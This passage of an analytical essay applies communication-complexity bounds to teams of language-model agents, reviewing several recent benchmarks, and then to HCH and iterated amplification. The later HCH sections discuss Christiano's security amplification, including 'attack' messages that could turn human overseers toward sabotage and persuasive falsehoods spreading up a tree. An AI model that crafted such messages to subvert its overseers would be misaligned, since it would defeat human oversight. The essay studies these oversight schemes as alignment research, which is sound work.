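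Suppose theory-building starts with 1,000 candidate theories, and Alice's data rule out some while Bob's rule out others. If any set of theories can survive each person's data, finding out whether one theory fits all the data is disjointness again. But if the theories are 1,000 possible values of a physical constant, and each person's data leave a range of values, Alice can send the two ends of her range and Bob can reply whether it overlaps his, using 21 bits in total. A proof that theory-building needs heavy communication would have to show that real evidence rules out theories in the irregular patterns found in the hard inputs to disjointness.

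An insight often fits in a sentence, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem can't give a bound larger than the number of bits in that sentence. Proving a larger bound would take a reduction, which would first require defining which facts each person holds, what they both already know, and which ideas count as solutions. Defining the solutions may be the hardest part, because many different ideas could be acceptable and a team needs to find only one.

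## Do teams of language models run into these limits?

When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested teams, they decided in advance which agent would send what to whom. Most teams of language models have to work this out for themselves, which gives them more ways to fail. Their messages may be too small to hold the information the answer depends on, the agents may send the wrong facts, or the agent that answers may misuse the facts it receives. The bounds in earlier sections apply only to the first of these failures. In the other two, the team does worse than its channels allow.

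Chu and Shen designed experiments to tell these causes apart. They generated small cases from known probabilities so they could compute the best possible forecast from any set of messages. They also recorded which facts reached the final reader, the language model that gives the answer. Their main tests used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and they repeated some of the tests with Gemma-4-E4B.

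### When agents exchange only probabilities

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If all combinations are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these forecasts, but if each sends its connector type, which takes one bit, both know whether the connectors match.

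Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose as

Δ_P = I(Y; U | S, P*).

Here Y is the right answer, U is all the private evidence, S is what everyone knows, and P* is the list of exact probabilities the agents would report. Δ_P is the information about the answer that the private evidence would still give someone who has seen the reports. For the connectors it is one bit, which is all the information there is about the answer.

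In a larger version, the order and the product each specify a connector, a capacity and a temperature, with two options for each. Chu and Shen found that when the agents sent only probabilities, which a formula then combined, each of the three models got 44 of 60 cases right. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well, because only 18 of the 64 possible pairings are compatible. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from sending only probabilities. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, the reader got all 60 right.

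Probabilities are enough for some tasks. In one, three agents must decide whether a machine is faulty. Each has its own sensor reading, which is right 70% of the time, and all three see the result of a shared inspection. The readings are independent given the machine's true condition, so the agents can combine their odds correctly by multiplying them and dividing by the odds from the inspection once for each agent after the first. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, and it and all three readings point to a fault. Each agent's odds are 3 × 7/3, or 7 to 1. Multiplying the three gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. With this rule, both Qwen models matched the exact answer on all 32 patterns of readings.

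Chu and Shen then varied Δ_P from zero to one bit by giving each of two agents half of a clue, with neither half useful alone. For Qwen3.5-27B, the penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts was within 0.03 bits of Δ_P in all nine settings. The penalty for Qwen3.5-9B was much further from Δ_P because the model made errors in estimating probabilities and reading the facts.

The theoretical limit the teams ran into here was not the capacity of the cut. In the machine task, the probabilities took up 33.6 tokens on average, more than the 24 tokens of the readings they replaced. Giving the connector agents more room for their forecasts wouldn't help.

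### Asking first

Chu and Shen also tested their version of the INDEX problem, which uses a service manual and an error code. The manuals had 16 or 64 entries, each with a label, as in "E017=1". Messages could total up to 64 tokens.

When nobody told the manual's holder the code, a fixed rule sent the first seven entries. These included the necessary entry in only 29 of 100 cases, but the reader got 74 right, partly by guessing. When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen models got all 100 right, using 28 tokens on average. Both methods also scored 100 when everyone knew the code from the start, so asking helped because it told the manual's holder what to look for.

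But the INDEX bound doesn't explain the 26 errors, because a 64-entry table needs only 64 bits and 64 tokens can hold about 1,000. Labelling the entries wasted nearly all of that capacity, since the complete labelled table took 460 tokens, or about seven per bit. When Chu and Shen wrote the table in hexadecimal, with one character for every four entries, the table and the code together took at most 33 tokens. The reader then got all 50 sampled cases right without anyone asking first.

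With 1,024 entries, the bound is much closer to the budget. A message that always works must hold about 1,024 bits, and 64 tokens hold between 960 and 1,088 at 15 to 17 bits each. The manual's holder would therefore have needed an almost perfect code to make a question unnecessary. The hexadecimal code conveyed only about four bits per token, so most of the table didn't fit. The reader got 18 of 25 cases right, compared with all 25 when it asked first.

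### Sending the wrong facts

When the Qwen models themselves chose which entries to send, without knowing the code, they sent fewer than the seven that would fit. Qwen3.5-9B sent 2.8 on average and Qwen3.5-27B sent 4.9. Their prompts recommended at most five. The necessary entry arrived in only 10 of 100 cases with Qwen3.5-9B and 19 of 100 with Qwen3.5-27B.

Asking first also fails when the agent doesn't send the question. Gemma left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always by sending an empty message. Its team got 35 cases right, compared with 37 when the fixed rule sent entries without a question. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. Qwen3.5-9B sometimes left out the code too, more often with a larger budget. The reader then usually gave its guess with complete certainty.

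The agents could also discuss the orders and products in turn. When they did, the two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of 60 cases right. Chu and Shen checked the 17 errors and found that a necessary fact was missing each time, and that the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The instructions contributed to the errors, in part because the first speaker's prompt recommended sending no more than two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted into its share of the tokens.

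In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested agents that, unlike these, didn't know that their partners held different facts. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, uses a design from social psychology called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong choice. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two have facts that together rule out the tunnel. The hill is the right choice, but no agent can work this out from its own facts.

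Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks on 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. In the evacuation task, each agent could have shared its private fact in one sentence, so the number of bits needed was hardly an obstacle. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once someone had stated it, but rarely tried to find out what the others knew. More rounds of discussion and different prompts did not remove the problem, and larger groups did worse. Giving agents a structured way to exchange information helped substantially.

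Human groups also do worse when the facts are split among their members. On three of the tasks, talking raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had every fact reached 60.4%. Talking raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents that had every fact reached 73.3%. The gap on the full benchmark results partly from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only tasks that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its share of them.

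### Misusing the right facts

The whole 1,024-entry table fits in 256 tokens of hexadecimal. Qwen3.5-27B received all of it, along with the error code, and still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with the limit on the reader's reasoning raised from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the reader got all 25 right. The sample is small, but these errors can't have come from missing bits. Asking first had avoided them, but the models processed about 42,600 tokens per case, compared with 5,100 for reading the whole table.

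In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a common arrangement in which a main agent sees a broad context and an executor takes the next step. The main agent, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, could send at most 128 tokens to the executor, Qwen3.5-9B. They scored a step as correct if the executor chose both the right target, such as a file, and the right type of action. The table compares three conditions on two benchmarks.

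| Benchmark | No message | Short message | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |

The ContextBench results are the reverse of what the data processing inequality would suggest. The executor did far better with the summary than with the full context, and worse with the full context than with no message.

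A short message can also fail even when it preserves all the relevant information. Xie and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0 there is a task and an executor that makes no errors with the full context, but errs at least 1/2 − ε of the time with a much shorter message containing the same information about the right action. Their executor can read only certain forms of message, whereas the two-party model puts no limit on what Bob can compute. Real executors have a milder version of this problem. When the researchers rewrote messages in a stricter code with the same content, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark and by 6 on ContextBench, but did not fall on a function-calling test.

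They also gave identical messages to eight different executors. DeepSeek-R1 found the right target 73% of the time and GLM-5 74%. After finding it, DeepSeek-R1 chose the right action in 99% of cases and GLM-5 in only 55%. Many of the errors came from choosing to read a file when the scoring required an edit. Reading first can be sensible, so the scoring may explain part of this difference.

### Teams of up to 100

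Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested much larger teams, made up of DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The agents divided the data equally and could use direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. There were 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels:

- **Level I:** one agent can combine a short summary from each of the others, as when finding the largest number. This takes on the order of N messages for N agents.
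- **Level II:** each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours, as with running totals. This also takes order N.
- **Level III:** any agent's result may depend on anyone's data, as in sorting or deciding whether a network is connected. This takes between order N log N and order N².

The levels describe how much a good plan would communicate, so they aren't proven minimums for each task. Every agent has to give the complete answer, and the success rate is the share of agents that get it right. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with these results averaged over the three ways of communicating:

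| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0% |

DeepSeek's overall average was 36.9%, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, while the other two did best with direct messages.

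Teams succeed less often as tasks require more communication, but this doesn't show that they failed because they couldn't send enough bits. In one run, 100 agents had to find the bitwise XOR of their data and submitted 12 different answers. All the answers that Liu and colleagues quote from this run fit into 8 bits. One agent could have collected an 8-bit report from each of the others and sent back the result, using under 1,600 bits in total. Agents often did find a suitable plan. When a team of 20 looked for the largest number, nearly all the messages went to a single agent.

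Liu and colleagues also classified the failures in about 300 runs. In 37% of the runs, agents answered before hearing from enough of the others. In 30% they ended up with different answers, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these failures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well and reason badly about what they receive. But the most common failure was answering too early, which left agents without facts they could have had.

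The larger teams also faced larger problems, because each agent's share of the data stayed the same size. When a single GPT-OSS-120B agent received all the data for the Level III tasks, its success fell from 80% on inputs meant for two agents to 10% on inputs meant for 100. Problem size therefore probably explains part of the decline in the table. Coordination's contribution to the decline is hard to determine, because the team results that Liu and colleagues compare with this baseline don't match their own averages for the model.

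### Is it worth dividing a long task?

The data processing inequality also seems to favour a single agent over a chain that passes notes. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that this argument assumes the agent uses a long text as well as it uses a short one. Their model measures each loss as a reduction in the logarithm of the chance of success. A step's loss grows by λ for every token the agent has already read, each step adds k tokens, and a handoff costs h and adds a note of s tokens. If a new agent takes over at every step, dividing the task is better when the number of steps L satisfies

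L > 2(h + λs)/(λk).

Losses from handoffs are proportional to L, while the single agent's extra losses grow with the square of L. With illustrative values of h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, k = 400 and s = 300, dividing the task is better from 22 steps on, but if λ is zero, it is never better.

Anchan and Sen tested this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep a ledger's running balance. Some transactions cancel or release an amount from up to 12 steps back and identify it only by its number. The residual function therefore depends only on the balance and the last 12 transactions, which take a few hundred bits to store however long the ledger is. The notes averaged 183 tokens, enough for about 3,000 bits.

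The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when it had read fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it had read more than 36,000. Each handoff lowered the chance of success by an estimated 3.5%, though the uncertainty range includes no loss at all. With a new agent every five transactions, the team got the final balance right more often at every length:

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every five |
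|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The model predicted that dividing the work starts to help at about ten transactions, but the experiment included no ledgers shorter than 20. The success rates calculated from the model were within nine percentage points of the observed rates. Anchan and Sen settled the details of that calculation only after all the runs were complete, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than if they had made the forecast beforehand.

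Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divided texts of 128,000 tokens among worker models that each reported once to a manager. They distinguish three sources of loss: links between the parts, the length of what each model reads, and poor combination of the reports. Dividing the text helped most when short reports were enough. Llama-3.1-70B looked up a value correctly 15% of the time when it read everything, and 100% of the time when each worker read 16,000 tokens. On tasks such as finding the second-smallest number in a long list, its score rose from 9% to 57%, while GPT-4o scored 33% when it read the whole list. To find the second-smallest number, each worker must report its two smallest numbers, and another model wrote the instructions telling the workers to do this.

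Dividing a script into parts did not help Llama-3.1-70B identify a character whose name the researchers had hidden. The model did poorly even with the whole script, scoring 18%, and it scored between 4% and 17% with parts of it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the workers' reports omitting links between the parts. That could be a real communication limit, since the workers can't question one another, but nobody has proved a bound for this task.

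### How close were the budgets to the bounds?

This table compares a rough minimum for several of the tests with the room available, at 15 to 17 bits per token.

| Test | Bits needed | Room for messages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product fit the order? | at most 6 | about 1,000 bits | 60 of 60 with facts, 44 of 60 with probabilities |
| 64-entry table, without asking first | 64 | about 1,000 bits | 25 of 25 in hexadecimal |
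| 1,024-entry table, 64 tokens, without asking first | about 1,024 | 960 to 1,088 bits | 18 of 25 |
| The same table, 256 tokens | about 1,024 | about 4,000 bits | 22 of 25, or 25 of 25 with more reasoning |
| Ledger, for each note | a few hundred | about 3,000 bits | 10% to 64% |
| Evacuation and similar choices | about a sentence from each agent | several rounds of discussion | 30.1% |

Only the test with the 1,024-entry table and 64 tokens had a budget close to the number of bits required. In the other tests, errors came from the format of the messages, the choice of facts or how the models used those facts.

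Most of these tasks are synthetic, with a known answer and a neat division of the facts. The benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used are closer to real software work, but nobody knows the minimum communication they require. Many of the models are also small or date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing facts and reading long texts.

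## Do cut bounds limit recursive schemes such as HCH?

HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can ask a machine subquestions. The machine answers each one exactly as that person would if they also had the machine, so each subquestion can lead to further subquestions, without end. Paul Christiano uses this infinite tree as an idealized model of what a person would conclude with unlimited help.

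Iterated amplification approaches the HCH tree one level at a time, since each new model imitates a team built from copies of the last one. If each worker may ask two subquestions and the imitation is perfect, a hundred rounds give a model that can replace a tree of more than 2^100 workers, without anyone having to run the whole tree.

An infinite tree can transmit any number of bits in total. A cut bound can limit it only if part of the input lies behind a few low-capacity channels, so whether the bound applies depends on where the input is stored and who can read it.

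### The low-bandwidth overseer

In Saunders's terms, a high-bandwidth overseer is an assistant who reads as much as their time allows. At 200 words a minute, such an overseer can read about 3,000 words in 15 minutes. That is at most about 60,000 bits, which is more than enough for both calendars. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a small finite set, including both the question they receive and their helpers' replies.

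The reason for such a severe limit is security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explains that some messages, which he calls attacks, might turn a person against the group's purpose, as a clever argument for sabotage could. Adding more copies of the person doesn't help, because the same argument would work on all of them. He hopes instead that helpers can break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

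Christiano measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would pick Q. Half the time, this person picks a subquestion that comes up in answering some other random question. If each question has 16 subquestions, the chance of reaching a given subquestion through a given parent is 1/32 of the parent's own chance, which adds 5 bits. The subquestion is therefore simpler than its parent only if it's easy to reach in other ways. For example, a question about the date of an event can come up in many different enquiries.

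Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions contain no attack, but unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10^30. Saunders treats these figures as sizes for the set of inputs an overseer may see. The two readings are compatible. If attacks have a total probability below 10^−8, every question more probable than 10^−8 is safe, and there can be at most 10^8 such questions because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

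Choosing one of 10^8 inputs takes log₂ 10^8, or about 27 bits, and choosing one of 10^30 takes about 100. 27 bits are enough to specify any five lower-case letters, and 100 bits any 21. The safety figures are guesses. Christiano estimates that ten people could write and try two million questions a year, so 10^8 would take them 50 years by hand. But he expects a deliberate search to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

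### Two trees for the calendar question

Suppose only one helper's subtree holds A's calendar, and the rest of the tree holds C's. The rest of the tree may consult that subtree once, with a 27-bit question and a 27-bit reply, so only 54 bits cross the cut between them. Answering the calendar question requires 1,000 bits when only one side must learn the answer, or about 483 if rare errors are acceptable. This tree must therefore fail on some calendars, however many helpers work on either side. Messages of 100 bits would raise the total only to 200.

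Consulting the subtree more times removes the obstacle. If each consultation carries 54 bits, at least 19 consultations are necessary for an answer without errors, and 39 are enough. In each one, the caller names a block of slots and the subtree returns up to 26 entries. Helpers on the other side then compare these entries with C's calendar, a few at a time.

Now suppose that every helper can look up any slot in either calendar. The tree can then settle the question by halving the range:

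1. The person at the top asks one helper about slots 1 to 500 and another about slots 501 to 1,000.
2. Each helper halves the range again and passes the halves to two more helpers.
3. After ten halvings, each range contains a single slot. The helper at that leaf of the tree looks it up in both calendars and reports whether both people are free.
4. Every other helper reports "yes" if at least one of their own helpers did.

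Naming a range takes two 10-bit numbers and the reply takes one bit, so a worker exchanges 21 bits with each helper. A worker in the middle sees 22 bits, from the question and two replies. A leaf also sees 22 bits, from the question and two calendar entries. Both are within the 27-bit limit.

This is consistent with the bound. If we draw a cut around A's calendar alone, each of the 1,000 leaves fetches one entry across it, so the required 1,000 bits do cross, although no leaf sees more than one of them. Limiting what each worker can see therefore doesn't limit the total that all the workers can carry across a cut. The tree is still limited by the capacity of the lines between the two offices, however, so if all the workers sat in C's office, they would still need 100 minutes to fetch A's entries.

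A chain of assistants can divide the work similarly if each can read both calendars. The table compares these arrangements, assuming the team must never make a mistake.

| Arrangement | Longest message between workers | Bits that cross between the calendars | Does it always work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtree with A's calendar, consulted once | 27 bits | 54 | No |
| The same subtree, consulted 39 times | 26 bits | about 1,234 | Yes |
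| Tree with lookups in both calendars | 20 bits | 1,000 | Yes |
| Chain that reads one calendar, then the other | 27 bits | 27 | No |
| Chain that looks up each slot in both calendars | 1 bit | 1,000 | Yes |

The last chain takes 1,000 turns if each assistant checks one slot, while the tree takes ten levels down and ten back up. Assistants in the tree also get the question before they read, which avoids the long notes that one-way chains need when the question comes last.

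Some information, such as preferences a user hasn't yet told anyone, can't be copied to every leaf. Nayebi's bound gives a rough figure of 6,600 bits for 1,000 unrelated objectives, which would mean about 250 messages of 27 bits between the user and the tree. Adding helpers doesn't reduce this number.

### Passing on what nobody has read

Naming ranges works only for short calendars. With a million slots, two slot numbers take 40 bits, which exceeds the 27-bit limit. Meta-execution, Christiano's scheme for low-bandwidth work, avoids this by using pointers. A message contains a little text and some pointers to other messages, and a helper can open a pointer or pass it on unopened.

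A million-slot calendar can be stored as a tree of messages, each with pointers to the two halves of its part of the calendar. A helper might receive the question "Does any slot suit both [red] and [blue]?", where [red] and [blue] are pointers to the two calendars. The helper opens both, then asks a second helper the same question about the first halves and a third helper about the second halves. The question has the same wording at every level, so helpers need no larger window for a million slots than for a thousand.

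A short reply can therefore give access to a whole calendar, whose contents count as crossing bits when someone opens it. In the subtree example, the 54-bit limit holds only if the messages contain no pointers that let the caller read more.

Meta-execution can also have a budget. In Christiano's sketch, the tree might start with 10^9 operations. Opening a message uses one operation, as does asking a question and reading its reply. If each operation moves at most two 27-bit messages, no cut can carry more than about 54 billion bits. This bound applies to the whole tree and depends as much on the budget as on the size of each window.

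### When the workers share most of the input

The simulation argument requires the input to be divided between the two sides of the cut. In the tree with lookups, every worker can read both calendars, so a cut between workers gives no useful bound.

Workers can also share most of the input and still need to communicate a great deal. Suppose three people want to know whether any slot suits them all, and each of three workers sees two of the calendars, with a different one missing for each. This is the number-on-the-forehead model, in which each player sees every input except the one on their own forehead. Every cut leaves two workers on the same side, and together they see all three calendars, so at most the one-bit answer needs to cross.

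The workers do need to send much more than one bit. *Deterministic Lifting Theorems for One-Way Numbers-on-Forehead Communication* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) gives a new proof that three workers who speak once each, in a fixed order, need on the order of n bits for n slots if they use no randomness. No cut bound can prove this, because putting any two of the workers on the same side leaves the messages between them uncounted.

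Much less is known when the workers may use randomness and sometimes err. The discrepancy method gives a lower bound of only order √n bits, even when each worker speaks only once. Yang and Zhang report that most researchers expect the true figure to be order n, but nobody has proved it.

Sharing inputs can also make a task easier. Suppose three workers must decide, without randomness, whether three n-bit numbers add up to a given total. They must exchange on the order of n bits if each knows only one number, but on the order of √n bits are enough if each knows the other two numbers instead.

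Yang and Zhang also adapt the INDEX problem to this setting. Several workers know the table, but each lacks one of the inputs that together determine the position to look up. Another worker has all of these inputs but can't see the table. If that worker speaks last and the team uses no randomness, the others must send a number of bits proportional to the table's length. If that worker can name the position first, roughly the logarithm of the table's length is enough. Copying the table to more workers doesn't remove the advantage of naming the position first.

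For this bound to hold with k workers who know the table, each hidden input must be 2^(k+1) times as long as the table. That is 8 times as long with two such workers and 2,048 times with ten. The bound therefore becomes small compared with the whole input as the team grows.

Proving strong bounds for large teams would also settle famous open problems. Yang and Zhang note that if about log₂ n workers who each speak once needed more than order log n bits to compute some function, then a well-studied class of small circuits could not compute it. For n = 1,000, that is about ten workers, far fewer than an HCH tree would have. We therefore shouldn't expect current methods to give strong bounds for large trees whose workers share most of the input.

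### Short questions that take long work

Since one side can always send its whole input, cut bounds are uninformative for short questions that take a lot of computation.

Suppose two workers each see half of a chessboard and must decide whether White can force a win. Each square takes 4 bits to describe, so one worker can send their 32 squares in 128 bits, which fit in five 27-bit messages, and the other can reply with a one-bit answer. The two-party model doesn't count the computation the second worker needs to search every possible game.

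A person with 15 minutes can't do that search, so the work has to be split among many people, who may need to pass along far more than 129 bits of intermediate results. Communication complexity doesn't count these results as necessary, because a worker with unlimited computation could recompute them. A proof that a tree of short-lived workers needs them would have to limit what each worker can compute, which leads back to hard questions about circuits. Yang and Zhang note that strong enough bounds for some problems with just three number-on-the-forehead players would establish a long-sought tradeoff between the size and depth of circuits.

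### Can one-day workers invent a new method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano with a case of this kind. Copies of an intelligent agent know arithmetic and could learn algebra in a day, but each copy stops after one day. Yudkowsky asked how a system of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing out the full matrix of them. He ruled out the answer that the copies could blindly operate a machine running some other intelligence.

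Yudkowsky objects that an agent can't learn calculus and then build on it in a day, and he can't see how the understanding could exist in pieces. As stated, this is not a cut argument, because he doesn't divide an input between two groups or limit the number of bits that pass between them. The request fits in a sentence, so every copy can have it. A day isn't an especially narrow window either, since an agent reading 200 words a minute for eight hours can read 96,000 words.

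Christiano replied that people with only a short time would, with enough help, eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought the dispute was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to resolve it with experiments on simpler tasks. In a later discussion he argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise. For example, helpers could each represent a different condition that a theory must satisfy. Intuition would then mainly be a faster way to reach the same conclusions as the formal method.

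The calendar tree supports part of this reply. None of its helpers sees more than 22 bits or needs to know what a calendar is for, yet together they answer a question about 2,000 bits of data. But the method of halving the range came from outside the tree, and Yudkowsky was asking how the helpers could find a method that none of them understood at the start.

He also worried about safety, because if good people each carry out one step of a calculation they don't understand, their goodness doesn't control what the calculation does. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing harmful aims and combine them without introducing any harmful search for results. Whether that works doesn't depend on how many bits can cross a cut, and a tree that can carry more bits could do more harm as well as more good.

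### Skill that works only on whole sentences

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised an objection that comes closer to a cut bound. A bilingual person may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how. The skill is in the person's brain, and using it may require reading the whole sentence. A low-bandwidth overseer never sees a whole sentence unless it is short, so the tree can't use this skill fully, however many copies of the person it contains.

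We can draw a cut around the person's memory. A low-bandwidth overseer has at most 10^8 possible inputs. If each reply takes at most 27 bits, everything the tree can learn from the person fits in a table of about 2.7 billion bits, or roughly 340 megabytes. That is enough to hold a very large dictionary, so the table's size probably limits the tree less than having to consult it only with short inputs.

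Suppose, as an extreme case, that the person had memorised a random code word for every possible long sentence. Replies to short inputs would then contain no information about those code words, so no number of consultations would help. A calendar is different because each slot can be read by itself.

Real translation is somewhere in between. Words and short phrases carry much of the meaning, and helpers can ask whether a phrase is an idiom or how a grammatical rule combines its parts. How much of a translator's skill they could recover this way is unknown, and no theorem about communication settles it. Finding out would require measuring how well people can translate from short pieces.

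Christiano accepts the loss and would go on breaking tasks down, even if the system eventually knew no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", one who can answer only the billion most common questions. He cares whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by learning to use outside information, including human experts. The system would have to weigh the benefits of consulting such experts against the risks.

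Wei Dai thinks the loss could extend to helpfulness. Understanding what a user means and leaving the user in control may also depend on knowledge that people can apply only to a whole request. Helpers who see only fragments might take requests too literally without noticing. Learning these skills from outside experts brings back the original problem. An expert who sees whole requests could also be exposed to an attack, and one who sees only fragments has the same gaps as the overseer.

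Christiano does not claim to know which small set of questions would be enough. If such a set exists, a giant lookup table of a person's answers to those questions could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour when used enough times. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will rest on a core of reasoning people understand, and otherwise expects it to rest on a messier core learned from humans.

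### Interfaces between subproblems

Rafael Harth, who has written about how people might decompose problems, proposes that a real subproblem differs from general progress in having a short solution. The solution includes only the information that matters for the rest of the problem. An hour's thought about a chess position may produce many ideas that are hard to summarise. But if the subproblem is to assess one move, and the move is terrible, the rest of the analysis needs only that verdict.

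This resembles the rule for residual functions, since the length of a report depends on how many ways the work can affect the rest, not on how long the work took. Harth gives the example of a software project with 900,000 lines of code that splits into three parts of 300,000. If simple interfaces connect the parts, each team can ignore nearly everything the others do. He offers this as a guide to choosing subproblems and doesn't prove that any particular problem lacks a good division.

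John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can usually find such divisions. He thinks good interfaces are scarce and cites ordinary companies as evidence. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to write a better contract than the two would together. He makes the same argument about product designers and engineers. He also thinks the poor results of Ought's relay experiment were predictable.

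HCH might avoid some of the inefficiency of companies. Wei Dai points out that much of the inefficiency in economists' models of firms comes from people having different interests, while the copies in a tree could share goals. Identical copies would also need to work out only once how to coordinate. Wentworth replies that people can share goals without knowing what information others need. He also expects persuasive messages to travel up a large tree more easily than dull ones, whether or not they are true.

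Wentworth's examples don't show that too few bits cross between the specialists. At 150 words a minute, the owner and the lawyer can exchange 9,000 words in an hour, far more than many contracts contain. They may still leave out what matters, because the owner doesn't know which wishes raise legal problems and the lawyer doesn't know which legal details would change the owner's mind. The language-model teams in HiddenBench had the same difficulty.
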